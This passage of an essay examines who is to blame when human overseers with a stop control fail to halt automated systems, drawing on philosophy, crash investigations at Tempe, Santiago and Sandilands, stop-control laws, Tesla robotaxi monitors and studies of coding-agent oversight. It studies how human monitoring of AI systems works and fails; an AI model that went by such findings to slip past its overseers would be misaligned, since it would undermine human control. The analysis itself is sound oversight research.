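Manuel Vargas argues that there is often no suitable earlier choice. In his best-known example, a 15-year-old named Jeff decides to become a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular with girls. Decades later, as a manager, he lays off workers cruelly without thinking about it. He seems blameworthy, but at 15 he could not have foreseen those layoffs. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that he needed to foresee only that he would treat some people badly. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, also concludes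 that the problem is much less serious than Vargas suggests.

The reply works well for an overseer who starts watching a film, since they don't need to foresee which fault they will miss or whom it will hurt. It works less well for one who grows complacent. Someone who checks a reliable machine slightly less carefully each month never makes a single choice that stands out as wrong, and may not notice the change. The employer can detect it, for example by measuring how many test faults the overseer catches.

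Many lapses come from the job itself. If a company makes one person watch a screen for eight hours without a break, the company made the choice that led to the lapse. It controlled the roster and could have foreseen the result, because psychologists have known since the 1940s that attention falls during a long watch. Tracing a lapse back to an earlier choice can therefore lead to the employer as easily as to the overseer.

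Overseers who feel themselves falling asleep can stop the system before they lose the ability to watch it, so carrying on is also a choice. How much blame they deserve depends on what would have happened to them if they had stopped it. Someone who would have lost their job was much less free to choose than someone whose supervisor would have sent a replacement.

### The responsibility gap

Tracing responsibility may also fail to identify anyone. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. We normally hold an operator responsible for a machine that works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible for one that doesn't. The operating manual marks the boundary between their responsibilities, because it tells the operator what the machine will do and so gives the operator control over it. But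 a machine that keeps learning may do things that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted.

Matthias's example is a vehicle on Mars. If a technician on Earth steers it through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, nobody would blame the technician. If the vehicle instead steers itself into the hole, using what it has learned about the terrain since landing, the technician did not choose the route. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the mistake came from what the vehicle learned on Mars.

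The gap is probably narrower than Matthias suggests. Fischer and Tognazzini's reply to Vargas also applies here, because a manufacturer can foresee that a learning machine will make mistakes without knowing which ones. Matthias himself accepts that the maker of a learning elevator might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning of its dangers. He also says that giving up such machines is unrealistic, but a company can still choose where to use one, how fast it runs and what it can damage.

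Some harm will still be nobody's fault, because everyone involved took reasonable care. The victims can be compensated anyway, and Matthias points out that societies already share the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. Hiring an overseer just so that there is always somebody to blame would be a mistake. Matthias considers a version of this, in which a human expert would check and take responsibility for every diagnosis by a machine that detects lung cancer. He rejects it because hospitals would use the machine precisely where they had no expert.

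### The moral crumple zone

An overseer who can't really control a system may still get the blame when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators, misled by other readings, shut off the emergency pumps. The clogged equipment that started the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor, but early headlines blamed human error.

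Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, shows how certification can shift blame onto people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly to a stall. Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can count as having failed. The same could happen with stop-only oversight if a regulator approved a machine because a person could stop it, without checking whether people usually would.

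These operators did make mistakes, as Elish accepts, but she objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation. The operators also had far more control than a stop-only overseer, and they did harm partly by taking the wrong action. The examples therefore show more about how people assign blame than about how stop-only oversight fails.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and people mainly blamed the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the operators had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and because the accidents became public only after months of investigation. An overseer is probably most at risk of blame just after a well-publicised accident, when video of the overseer is available but an analysis of the software is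 not.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, also criticizes the rules themselves. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people can't do the required oversight. He argues that the policies therefore make faulty systems look legitimate without fixing them. His criticism is still relevant because keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American plans for AI in government, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

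Green's first claim is too strong if he means that human oversight never works. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and cite studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors. But his second claim holds as long as regulators approve systems without knowing whether the oversight works. His remedy is sensible either way. An organisation should have to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

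### Why overseers should keep some duties

Designers, employers and regulators can foresee an overseer's lapses and often share responsibility for them. This doesn't automatically reduce the overseer's own responsibility, or mean that overseers should never be blamed. On Sterz and colleagues' account, several people can be fully responsible for the same harm. If a company tolerates phones in the control room and an overseer uses one, both are at fault.

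Removing all individual duties could also make overseers less careful. Sterz and colleagues expect overseers to try harder to stay informed and attentive if they have to explain their conduct. But they also warn that someone who has to file a report after overriding a system may leave it alone to avoid justifying the decision. The effect therefore depends on what overseers have to answer for. It makes sense to hold them responsible for things within their control, such as arriving rested, putting away their phones, admitting when they are too tired, and stopping the system when the agreed signs of danger appear. Blaming them for every missed fault would be unfair and would give employers less reason to improve the job.

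Employers then need matching duties. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) recommend that organisations using AI agents assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to make it meaningful. Someone must also be accountable for the harm when nobody stops the system, but Perez observes that laws requiring a way to interrupt AI rarely settle who.

### Three overseers

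Suppose three people in different warehouses each watch an automated truck and have a button that stops it. In each warehouse, the truck hits a worker.

The first overseer was asleep when the truck went wrong. Her replacement had not arrived at the end of her eight-hour shift, and her supervisor had ordered her to stay for a second one after she told him she was exhausted. She had no self-control while asleep, and this was mainly the result of his choice. She might deserve a little blame if she felt herself falling asleep and could have stopped the truck without getting into serious trouble. If she had instead volunteered for the second shift to earn more, and claimed to be well rested, most of the blame would be hers. The company would still share the blame if its rules let anyone watch a truck for 16 hours.

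The second overseer is watching a film on his phone. He is rested, he knows that phones are forbidden, and the truck drifts towards the worker for ten seconds before it hits her. He is clearly to blame. He wanted to watch a film because the job is dull, but he could have resisted. If his managers knew that most overseers watched films and did nothing about it, they are also to blame.

If the truck had swerved without warning, the accident would have happened even if the overseer had not been watching the film. He would still have neglected his duty, and his employer could fairly discipline him for it, but his neglect would not have caused the worker's injury.

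The third overseer is watching closely when the truck swerves, two seconds before it hits the worker. He needs three seconds to realise what is happening and press the button. He isn't to blame, because he couldn't have prevented the accident. A fair standard is what a trained and attentive person can usually do, even if a colleague with exceptional reflexes might have stopped the truck in time. The people to question are those who let a truck run that fast near workers and relied on a person to stop it. The overseer would be to blame only if he had seen the same truck swerve that morning and neither stopped it nor told anyone.

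## How courts and laws have assigned responsibility

Real cases are less clear-cut than these three, partly because a court can judge only the people and organisations that prosecutors bring before it. There also seems to be no reported prosecution of a stop-only overseer. In the closest cases, the human could drive the vehicle as well as stop it, so a court could expect more of them than of a stop-only overseer.

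| Accident | What the human could do | Whom prosecutors took to court | Outcome | What investigators criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving test car, Tempe, 2018 | Brake, steer, accelerate or switch off the automation | The safety driver | Guilty plea, three years' probation | The driver's distraction, Uber's safety culture, Arizona's weak supervision of testing |
| High-speed train, Santiago de Compostela, 2013 | Drive by hand | The driver and a safety official | Prison sentence for the driver; official convicted, then acquitted on appeal | Mainly the driver's speed and inattention |
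| Tram, Sandilands, 2016 | Drive by hand | The driver and two organisations | Driver acquitted; organisations fined £14 million in total | The driver's probable loss of awareness, the organisations' poor grasp of the risk |

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. Uber told its safety drivers to watch the road and keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. Vasquez could take over at any moment by using the pedals or the wheel, or switch off the automation by pushing down a knob. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events.

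| Time before impact | What the car did | Where Vasquez was looking |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected Herzberg by radar and classed her as a vehicle | Down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Down |
| 2.6 s | Classed her as a bicycle, but not one in its path | Down |
| 1.5 s | Detected an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Down |
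| 1.2 s | Calculated that a collision was imminent and suppressed braking for one second | Down, then up at about 1 s |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | At the road |
| 0.02 s | Switched off automatic driving as Vasquez turned the wheel | At the road |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Its software never classified her as a pedestrian and did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road.

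Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. After the delay, the car would brake firmly only if that could avoid the collision, not if it could only soften the impact. Uber relied on the safety driver in these emergencies, but the car gave no warning when the delay began and alerted the driver only a fifth of a second before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

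An attentive driver would probably have had enough time to stop without a warning. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, with Herzberg about 74 m ahead and nothing blocking the view. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. This limit seems too strict. The NTSB subtracted the car's stopping time from the time it would take to reach Herzberg at full speed, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. On the NTSB's own figures, the car could stop in about 21 m, so a driver who braked fully a little over a second before the impact might just have avoided her. That leaves almost three seconds to notice her and react.

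Vasquez looked up about one second before the impact. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers later said that the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging app for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). If so, she was still not watching the road, but Uber would bear more of the blame for what distracted her.

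Her extra powers made little difference in Tempe, because the right response was to brake hard, and a button that applied full braking would have worked just as well. The case is therefore closer to stop-only oversight than her job description suggests.

The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause, but called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It said Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car and rarely checked the recordings from its driver-facing cameras. It had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked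 perfectly, the built-in system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

### One driver charged, no company

Local prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so they asked another county to decide on charges. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019), the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. That finding removed the conflict of interest, so the case went back to Maricopa County. Polk also thought the video of the collision probably gave a false impression, and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and when.

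Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a collision inevitable by leaving her alone in the car.

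The Tempe case is the best known of its kind, but it settles almost nothing about what the law expects of an overseer. The safety driver pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide how long a person can reasonably be expected to watch a car that drives itself. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, so no court ruled on the company's conduct either.

American prosecutors have also charged an ordinary motorist. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, ran a red light in California and killed two people in another car. The driver, who too could have steered or braked, faced manslaughter charges and later received probation. Newsday describes this as probably the first felony case against someone using a partly automated system.

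### The curve at Santiago de Compostela

In the Spanish case, the driver was controlling the train by hand, and the dispute was about automatic equipment that could have stopped it. On 24 July 2013, Francisco Garzón was driving a high-speed train towards Santiago de Compostela at about 200 km/h when the guard phoned him about passengers who were getting off at a later station. He lost track of where he was and braked too late for a curve with a limit of 80 km/h. The train derailed at 179 km/h, according to *Spanish train driver and safety director convicted over deadly 2013 crash* (2024), and about 80 people died.

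The train in the Angrois accident carried ETCS speed protection. *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?* (Bustos, 2026) explains that railway managers had switched it off in June 2012 because faults were causing unwanted stops and delays. They meant to leave it off for a month, but it was still off 13 months later. The older system that remained did not check the train's speed before the curve, so the driver's attention was the only protection. One expert said that ETCS would have prevented the accident if it had been working as far as the curve.

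In July 2024 a judge convicted Garzón and Andrés Cortabitarte, the former head of traffic safety at Adif, which manages Spain's railway infrastructure. Each received two and a half years in prison for manslaughter through gross negligence. According to Crónica Económica, the judge found that Garzón had neglected an elementary precaution by not checking where he was before answering a non-urgent call. Cortabitarte was responsible for the new line's safe operation, but Adif had not assessed the risk. Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* reports that contractors had already identified the curve as a possible place for a derailment.

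An appeal court acquitted Cortabitarte in January 2026, by two judges to one, and upheld Garzón's sentence. Bustos sets out the majority's reasons:

- No Spanish or EU rule in force in 2011 clearly required a further risk assessment.
- Nobody had proved with near-certainty that an assessment would have led Adif to install better protection and so prevented the accident.
- The court had to judge his decisions by what people knew in 2011, not by what they learned from the crash.

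The dissenting judge said that European standards did require an assessment, and that leaving it out had put the whole burden on the driver. Neither side can appeal further.

The second reason shows why convicting a manager is harder than convicting a driver. If Garzón had braked on time, the train would almost certainly have stayed on the track. An assessment could have prevented the accident only through other people's decisions. Suppose there was a 90% chance that it would have identified the danger, an 80% chance that Adif would then have installed equipment, and a 99% chance that the equipment would have worked. The chance of preventing the accident would be about 71% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.99), which is enough to make the omission serious but well short of near-certainty. Similarly, in a case involving an overseer, a prosecutor could show fairly easily that pressing the button would have worked,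 but could not so easily show that a shorter shift would have kept the overseer awake.

Large organisations also make it hard to find the right defendant. Investigating judges considered several dozen Adif managers and engineers as suspects, but only Cortabitarte went to trial, according to Praza Pública's *Non foi só erro humano, pero só un home foi condenado* (2026). Several judges complained that the company and the railway rules were so complex that it was hard to see who was responsible for what. Late in the trial, the prosecutors switched to supporting Cortabitarte's acquittal, according to Praza Pública's *Dúas xuízas dan a última palabra sobre Angrois* (2026). The appeal left Garzón as the only person convicted, although the courts had found safety failings on the line.

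In September 2026 the judge who had convicted the Alvia train driver recommended a partial pardon, according to RTVE's *La jueza informa a favor del indulto "parcial" al maquinista de Alvia* (2026). Lorenzo's *La jueza que condenó al maquinista del Alvia apoya su indulto* (2026) reports that she cited justice and fairness and repeated that the curve had not been safe. In October a judge suspended his imprisonment until the government decides on the pardon, according to González's *La jueza frena el ingreso en prisión del maquinista del Alvia* (2026). A pardon could reduce his punishment, but it would not make anyone else answerable for the missing protection. Separately, Bustos reports that the train operator Renfe and its insurer face compensation claims of more than €22 million.

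### Why the organisations paid at Sandilands

The prosecutions after the tram overturned at Sandilands had nearly the opposite result. British prosecutors decided against manslaughter charges. ORR, the rail regulator, instead charged the driver, Alfred Dorris, under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Under the same Act, it charged Transport for London, which was responsible for the network, and Tram Operations Limited, which ran the trams. In June 2023 a jury acquitted Dorris of failing to take reasonable care of his passengers. He argued that he had become disorientated, and did not claim to have been attentive throughout. Both organisations pleaded guilty, and in July a judge fined Transport for London £10 million and Tram Operations Limited £4 million.

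The difference from Santiago probably has much to do with the offence. Under the British Act, an organisation commits a crime by exposing people to a risk that it could reasonably have reduced, and the prosecutor need not prove that its failure caused a particular death. The organisation must show that it did what was reasonably practicable. Under a law like this, a missing risk assessment might have been enough to convict Adif as an organisation, without finding one manager guilty.

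This kind of offence suits stop-only oversight because a company that relies on a tired person to press a stop button creates a risk on every shift, even if no accident follows. The main drawback is that a fine may not hurt the people who made the decisions. Transport for London is a public body, so its fine came from money that could have paid for transport.

### Causes and fault

The NTSB found that Uber's practices contributed to Herzberg's death, and an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. These conclusions can both be correct, because a practice can contribute to an accident without being a crime. Accident investigators look for anything that could be changed to prevent another accident, including a weak safety culture or a badly placed sign. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant broke a particular law, and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable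 doubt.

Investigators usually avoid assigning blame. The NTSB says it does not assign fault, and American law bars its reports from civil lawsuits for damages. CIAF's *Informe final sobre el accidente grave ferroviario nº 0054/2013* (2014), the official Spanish report on the Santiago rail accident, likewise gives its purpose as finding causes in order to prevent accidents. People may speak more openly to investigators who are not trying to punish them.

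In practice the separation is imperfect. Readers can easily take "probable cause" to mean "the person to blame", especially when the cause is a named individual and the contributing factors are procedures. An investigation can also stop too early. The EU's railway agency criticised CIAF's report in 2016 for concentrating on the driver's error instead of the underlying causes. After two trains collided at Urda, in central Spain, in October 2026, killing 69 people, the transport minister soon drew attention to an "inexplicable" order from the control centre, according to Praza Pública. The order may well prove decisive, but investigators would still have to explain why one mistaken order could send a train into another.

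### Three laws on stopping an automated system

Legislators can decide before an accident who must be able to stop an AI system and who pays if nobody stops it.

| Law | Who must be able to stop the system | Who answers if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People appointed by the organisation using the system, with controls that its provider builds in | The provider or the user organisation can be fined for breaking its duties; other laws govern compensation |
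| German Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021 | A "technical supervisor"; the vehicle must also be able to stop safely by itself | The vehicle's keeper, even without fault; the supervisor or manufacturer may also be liable |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The vehicle itself; a licensed operator deals with problems when nobody on board is in charge | The company behind the system and the operator face penalties; an insurer pays victims |

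The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider of a high-risk system and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must build in the stop control required by Article 14 and explain the oversight measures in its instructions. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. Either organisation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching these duties. The Act sets no fine for the individual overseer, although national criminal law or an employer's disciplinary rules might still apply.

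These duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They add that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk under the Act, so an agent that handles office emails may never need an Article 14 stop control. Trains and road vehicles are also mostly exempt from these duties because the EU regulates them under separate laws.

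The Act has few provisions on compensating victims. They can sue under national law or, for products sold after 9 December 2026, under the EU's revised rules on defective products, which cover software. Those rules can make a manufacturer liable even if it was not careless, but the victim generally has to show that the product was defective, which may be difficult if the stop button worked and the overseer fell asleep.

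Germany has created the legal role closest to a stop-only overseer. A technical supervisor can switch off a driverless vehicle, but can also approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes when it can't continue normally. The supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously. The vehicle must alert the supervisor when it meets a problem, and must be able to bring itself to a safe state. This avoids much of the difficulty of staying alert, but only for problems the vehicle can detect.

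In Germany, a victim does not have to prove that the vehicle's supervisor was careless. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, is liable for the harm and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor. A supervisor who ignored an alarm could still be personally liable. This arrangement seems sensible because the victim is compensated even if the supervisor did nothing wrong.

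Britain goes further in rejecting constant human monitoring as a safeguard. Under the 2024 Act, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that is safe only because an alert person has a stop button therefore doesn't qualify. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. If the vehicle has a "user-in-charge", that person is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, but they must take over when it signals them to and gives them enough time, and they lose the immunity if they don't. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

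The British definition would not have protected someone in Vasquez's position. A test car that needs a safety driver is not yet self-driving under the Act, so the safety driver keeps the ordinary duties of a driver.

### Forty instruments, seven binding duties

Laws outside transport rarely require anyone to be able to stop an AI system. Perez examined forty laws, standards, company policies and other instruments, and only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. Three of those seven provide a way to stop a system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, an older South Korean law on information technology, and Vietnam's AI law. The others work indirectly, for example by suspending a service. California's law requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made, but the system keeps running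 for everyone else.

The figure of seven in forty somewhat understates how often the law imposes a binding duty. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and about a dozen are voluntary standards, principles or company commitments, which could hardly contain a binding duty. Nearly half of the remaining 15 or so contain one. Perez also left out vehicle codes, so the survey does not count rules like Germany's. The finding that only three instruments cover a running system is more informative, because it does not depend on how many chatbot laws are in the sample.

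Under the EU's AI Act, the overseer and the deployer can stop a running system. Public authorities cannot use the stop control, but they can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system and may give it up to fifteen working days to comply. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has a good reason not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the government and no institution has the job of using it.

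Vietnam's law sets out the duties most fully. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can order them to do so. This duty begins only after the incident, so it can limit further harm but does not help prevent the first accident.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill would mainly govern developers and the government, so a business that uses an AI agent would still have to decide which employee watches the agent and when that person should stop it.

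## People with a stop control over AI agents

A business that deploys an AI agent has to decide who watches it and what that person can do. Tesla, which runs a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, has changed its approach several times.

### The monitor in the passenger seat

When the service opened in June 2025, an employee called a safety monitor rode in the front passenger seat of every car. Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear what influence, if any, these monitors had over the car. According to Electrek, they had buttons to stop it or make it pull over. They had no steering wheel or pedals within reach, so they could do almost nothing except stop the car.

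Teslarati describes a ride soon after the launch in which the monitor pressed "Stop in Lane" on the central touchscreen when the car seemed to have trouble with a delivery truck parking in front of it. On another ride, the car could not make a left turn into a parking lot, and the monitor had to get out in the middle of the road, walk round to the driver's seat and make the turn by hand, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else*.

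A stop would have been a poor remedy for some of the cars' mistakes. *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla’s Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes two videos from the opening day. In one, a car hesitated at an intersection, entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic and crossed a double yellow line. In the other, a car braked hard after passing police vehicles that were not in its way. Stopping in the oncoming lane would have left the first car in danger, and stopping the second would have added to its unnecessary braking. Someone in the driver's seat could have steered the first car back or pressed the accelerator in the second.

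Tesla later moved the monitors, and eventually removed them from some cars.

| From | Who was in the car to watch it | What that person could do |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Monitor in the passenger seat | Stop the car or make it pull over |
| September 2025 | Monitor in the driver's seat on highway trips, in the passenger seat on others | Drive by hand on highway trips; otherwise as before |
| January 2026 | Nobody in a few cars; monitors followed in other cars | Unclear |
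| About September 2026, in the new Cybercab | Only the riders | Press a button that asks the car to pull over |

Tesla moved the safety monitors to the driver's seat in September 2025, when the service expanded onto highways. ArenaEV reports that Tesla called the move a "self-imposed cautious first step". A new Texas law on automated vehicles took effect the same day, and Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* suggests that the law may have been the real reason. The monitors got more controls just as the cars began to travel faster, and a late or crude stop does more harm at higher speeds.

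Tesla began offering robotaxi rides without a monitor in the car in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026), though monitors accompanied those cars in separate vehicles (The Drive, 2026). The Cybercab service followed about eight months later, and its cars had eight crashes in roughly the first two months, according to Loynds's *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026). Cybercab riders have a Stop button between the ceiling lights, for emergencies only, that requests an immediate pull-over, ends the ride and connects them to support staff (Tesla, *Cybercab Rider Guide*). The stop control has therefore passed from an employee whose job was to watch to a passenger who may be reading or asleep.

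### What the crash reports show

After almost a year of asking the US road safety regulator to keep its descriptions of robotaxi crashes confidential, Tesla released all 17 in May 2026. The crashes happened between July 2025 and March 2026, each with a monitor in the car, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Tesla describes monitors as present, asking for remote help and, in one case, hurt, but it never mentions one pressing a stop button.

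But the button could have done little in most of these crashes. In *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, Alvarez (2026) attributes eight to other road users, seven to contact while Tesla's system was driving, and two to remote driving. The Tesla was already standing still in six of the eight crashes attributed to others. Of the seven in which the system was driving, one involved a dog that ran into the road and another began with a burst tyre.

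In the other five cases, the car touched something stationary: a chain, a trailer hitch, a parked tow truck, a pole and a curb. An earlier stop might have prevented all five, but the monitor would have needed to see the problem coming, which was probably difficult from the passenger seat. The car that hit the tow truck did so with its left mirror, on the far side from the monitor, and the cars that hit the pole and the curb were reversing. The car that hit the chain was travelling at 6 mph (10 km/h), so if the monitor took two seconds to react, it would have travelled more than 5 m before braking began.

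These reports can't show how often monitors intervened. If a monitor stops a car and no crash follows, there is nothing to report, so the successful stops are missing. Tesla may also have left out a stop that came too late. To judge the monitors, one would need to know how many times they stopped the cars, how many of those stops were necessary, and how often they failed to stop a car in a dangerous situation.

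It is also unclear which monitors had only a stop button, because the published descriptions mention a monitor in the car but not which seat they were in. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel in a July 2025 crash, although other accounts put monitors in the passenger seat at that time.

### Crashes under remote driving

The crashes under remote driving also need separate treatment, because a person in another location had taken over from the automation and could steer. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes three of these crashes, including one that happened after the period covered by the 17 reports.

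- In July 2025, a monitor asked for help because the car would not move. A remote operator drove it up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In May 2026, a remote operator was getting a car out of a dead-end road in Houston and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

Crash reports leave out remote interventions that went well, so it is unsurprising that every intervention in them ended in a collision, though Electrek finds this notable. Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff drive remotely, so nobody outside the company can calculate a collision rate.

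The cases show that getting a stopped vehicle moving again has its own dangers. This matters for any overseer who can stop a machine but relies on someone else to restart it. Waymo, Tesla's main competitor, told a US senator that its remote staff give its cars advice, which the software may reject, but do not drive them.

### How often users approve and interrupt

Software agents produce better records than taxis, because the program can log every approval and interruption. Anthropic published figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). New users let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one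 message from the user and the next.

With practice, many people move from approving each action towards something like stop-only oversight, and they use the stop more often when they do. Part of this increase follows from the change itself, because someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one beforehand and has less need to interrupt.

Most of these interruptions were probably not emergency stops. According to Anthropic, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases). In 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures therefore don't measure how many harmful actions users prevented. It is also unclear whether 9% is too low, because nobody knows how many turns deserved an interruption.

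A high approval rate also doesn't show, by itself, that users have stopped checking requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. That figure is consistent with the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell and colleagues discuss, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But a perfectly careful user would approve 95% of requests if one in 20 were bad. Telling whether users are checking carefully requires knowing which requests were bad.

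### An experiment with hidden errors

In an experiment published in October 2026, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues planted errors in a coding agent's work. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before handing in each task, they had to get the code through automatic checks, and the researchers warned them that these covered only basic functions.

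The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect that the checks did not catch.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). They had not just accepted the code without reading it. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got.

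| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more in other ways. The largest drop-off came early, when people ran checks that missed what mattered. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence like this but did not see what it meant.

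A stop-only overseer would need to recognise the defect but not fix it. Participants recognised it in 32 of the 71 tasks (45%), including two in which they found it by other routes.

Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they had succeeded. They rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements, and in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect (79%), they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, the average rating was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. These ratings were useful mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, since some people call all their work thorough.

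Time spent was a clearer sign of whether participants resolved the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. They also weren't typing for 62% of the time in the successful tasks and 43% in the others, presumably because they were reading and thinking. A vigilance device that monitored keystrokes would therefore have rated participants as less attentive in the tasks where they succeeded. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure either.

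Programming skill mattered more than practice with agents. Self-described beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while people who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the result fits the idea that overseers need to know how to do the work themselves, and that experience with agents is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

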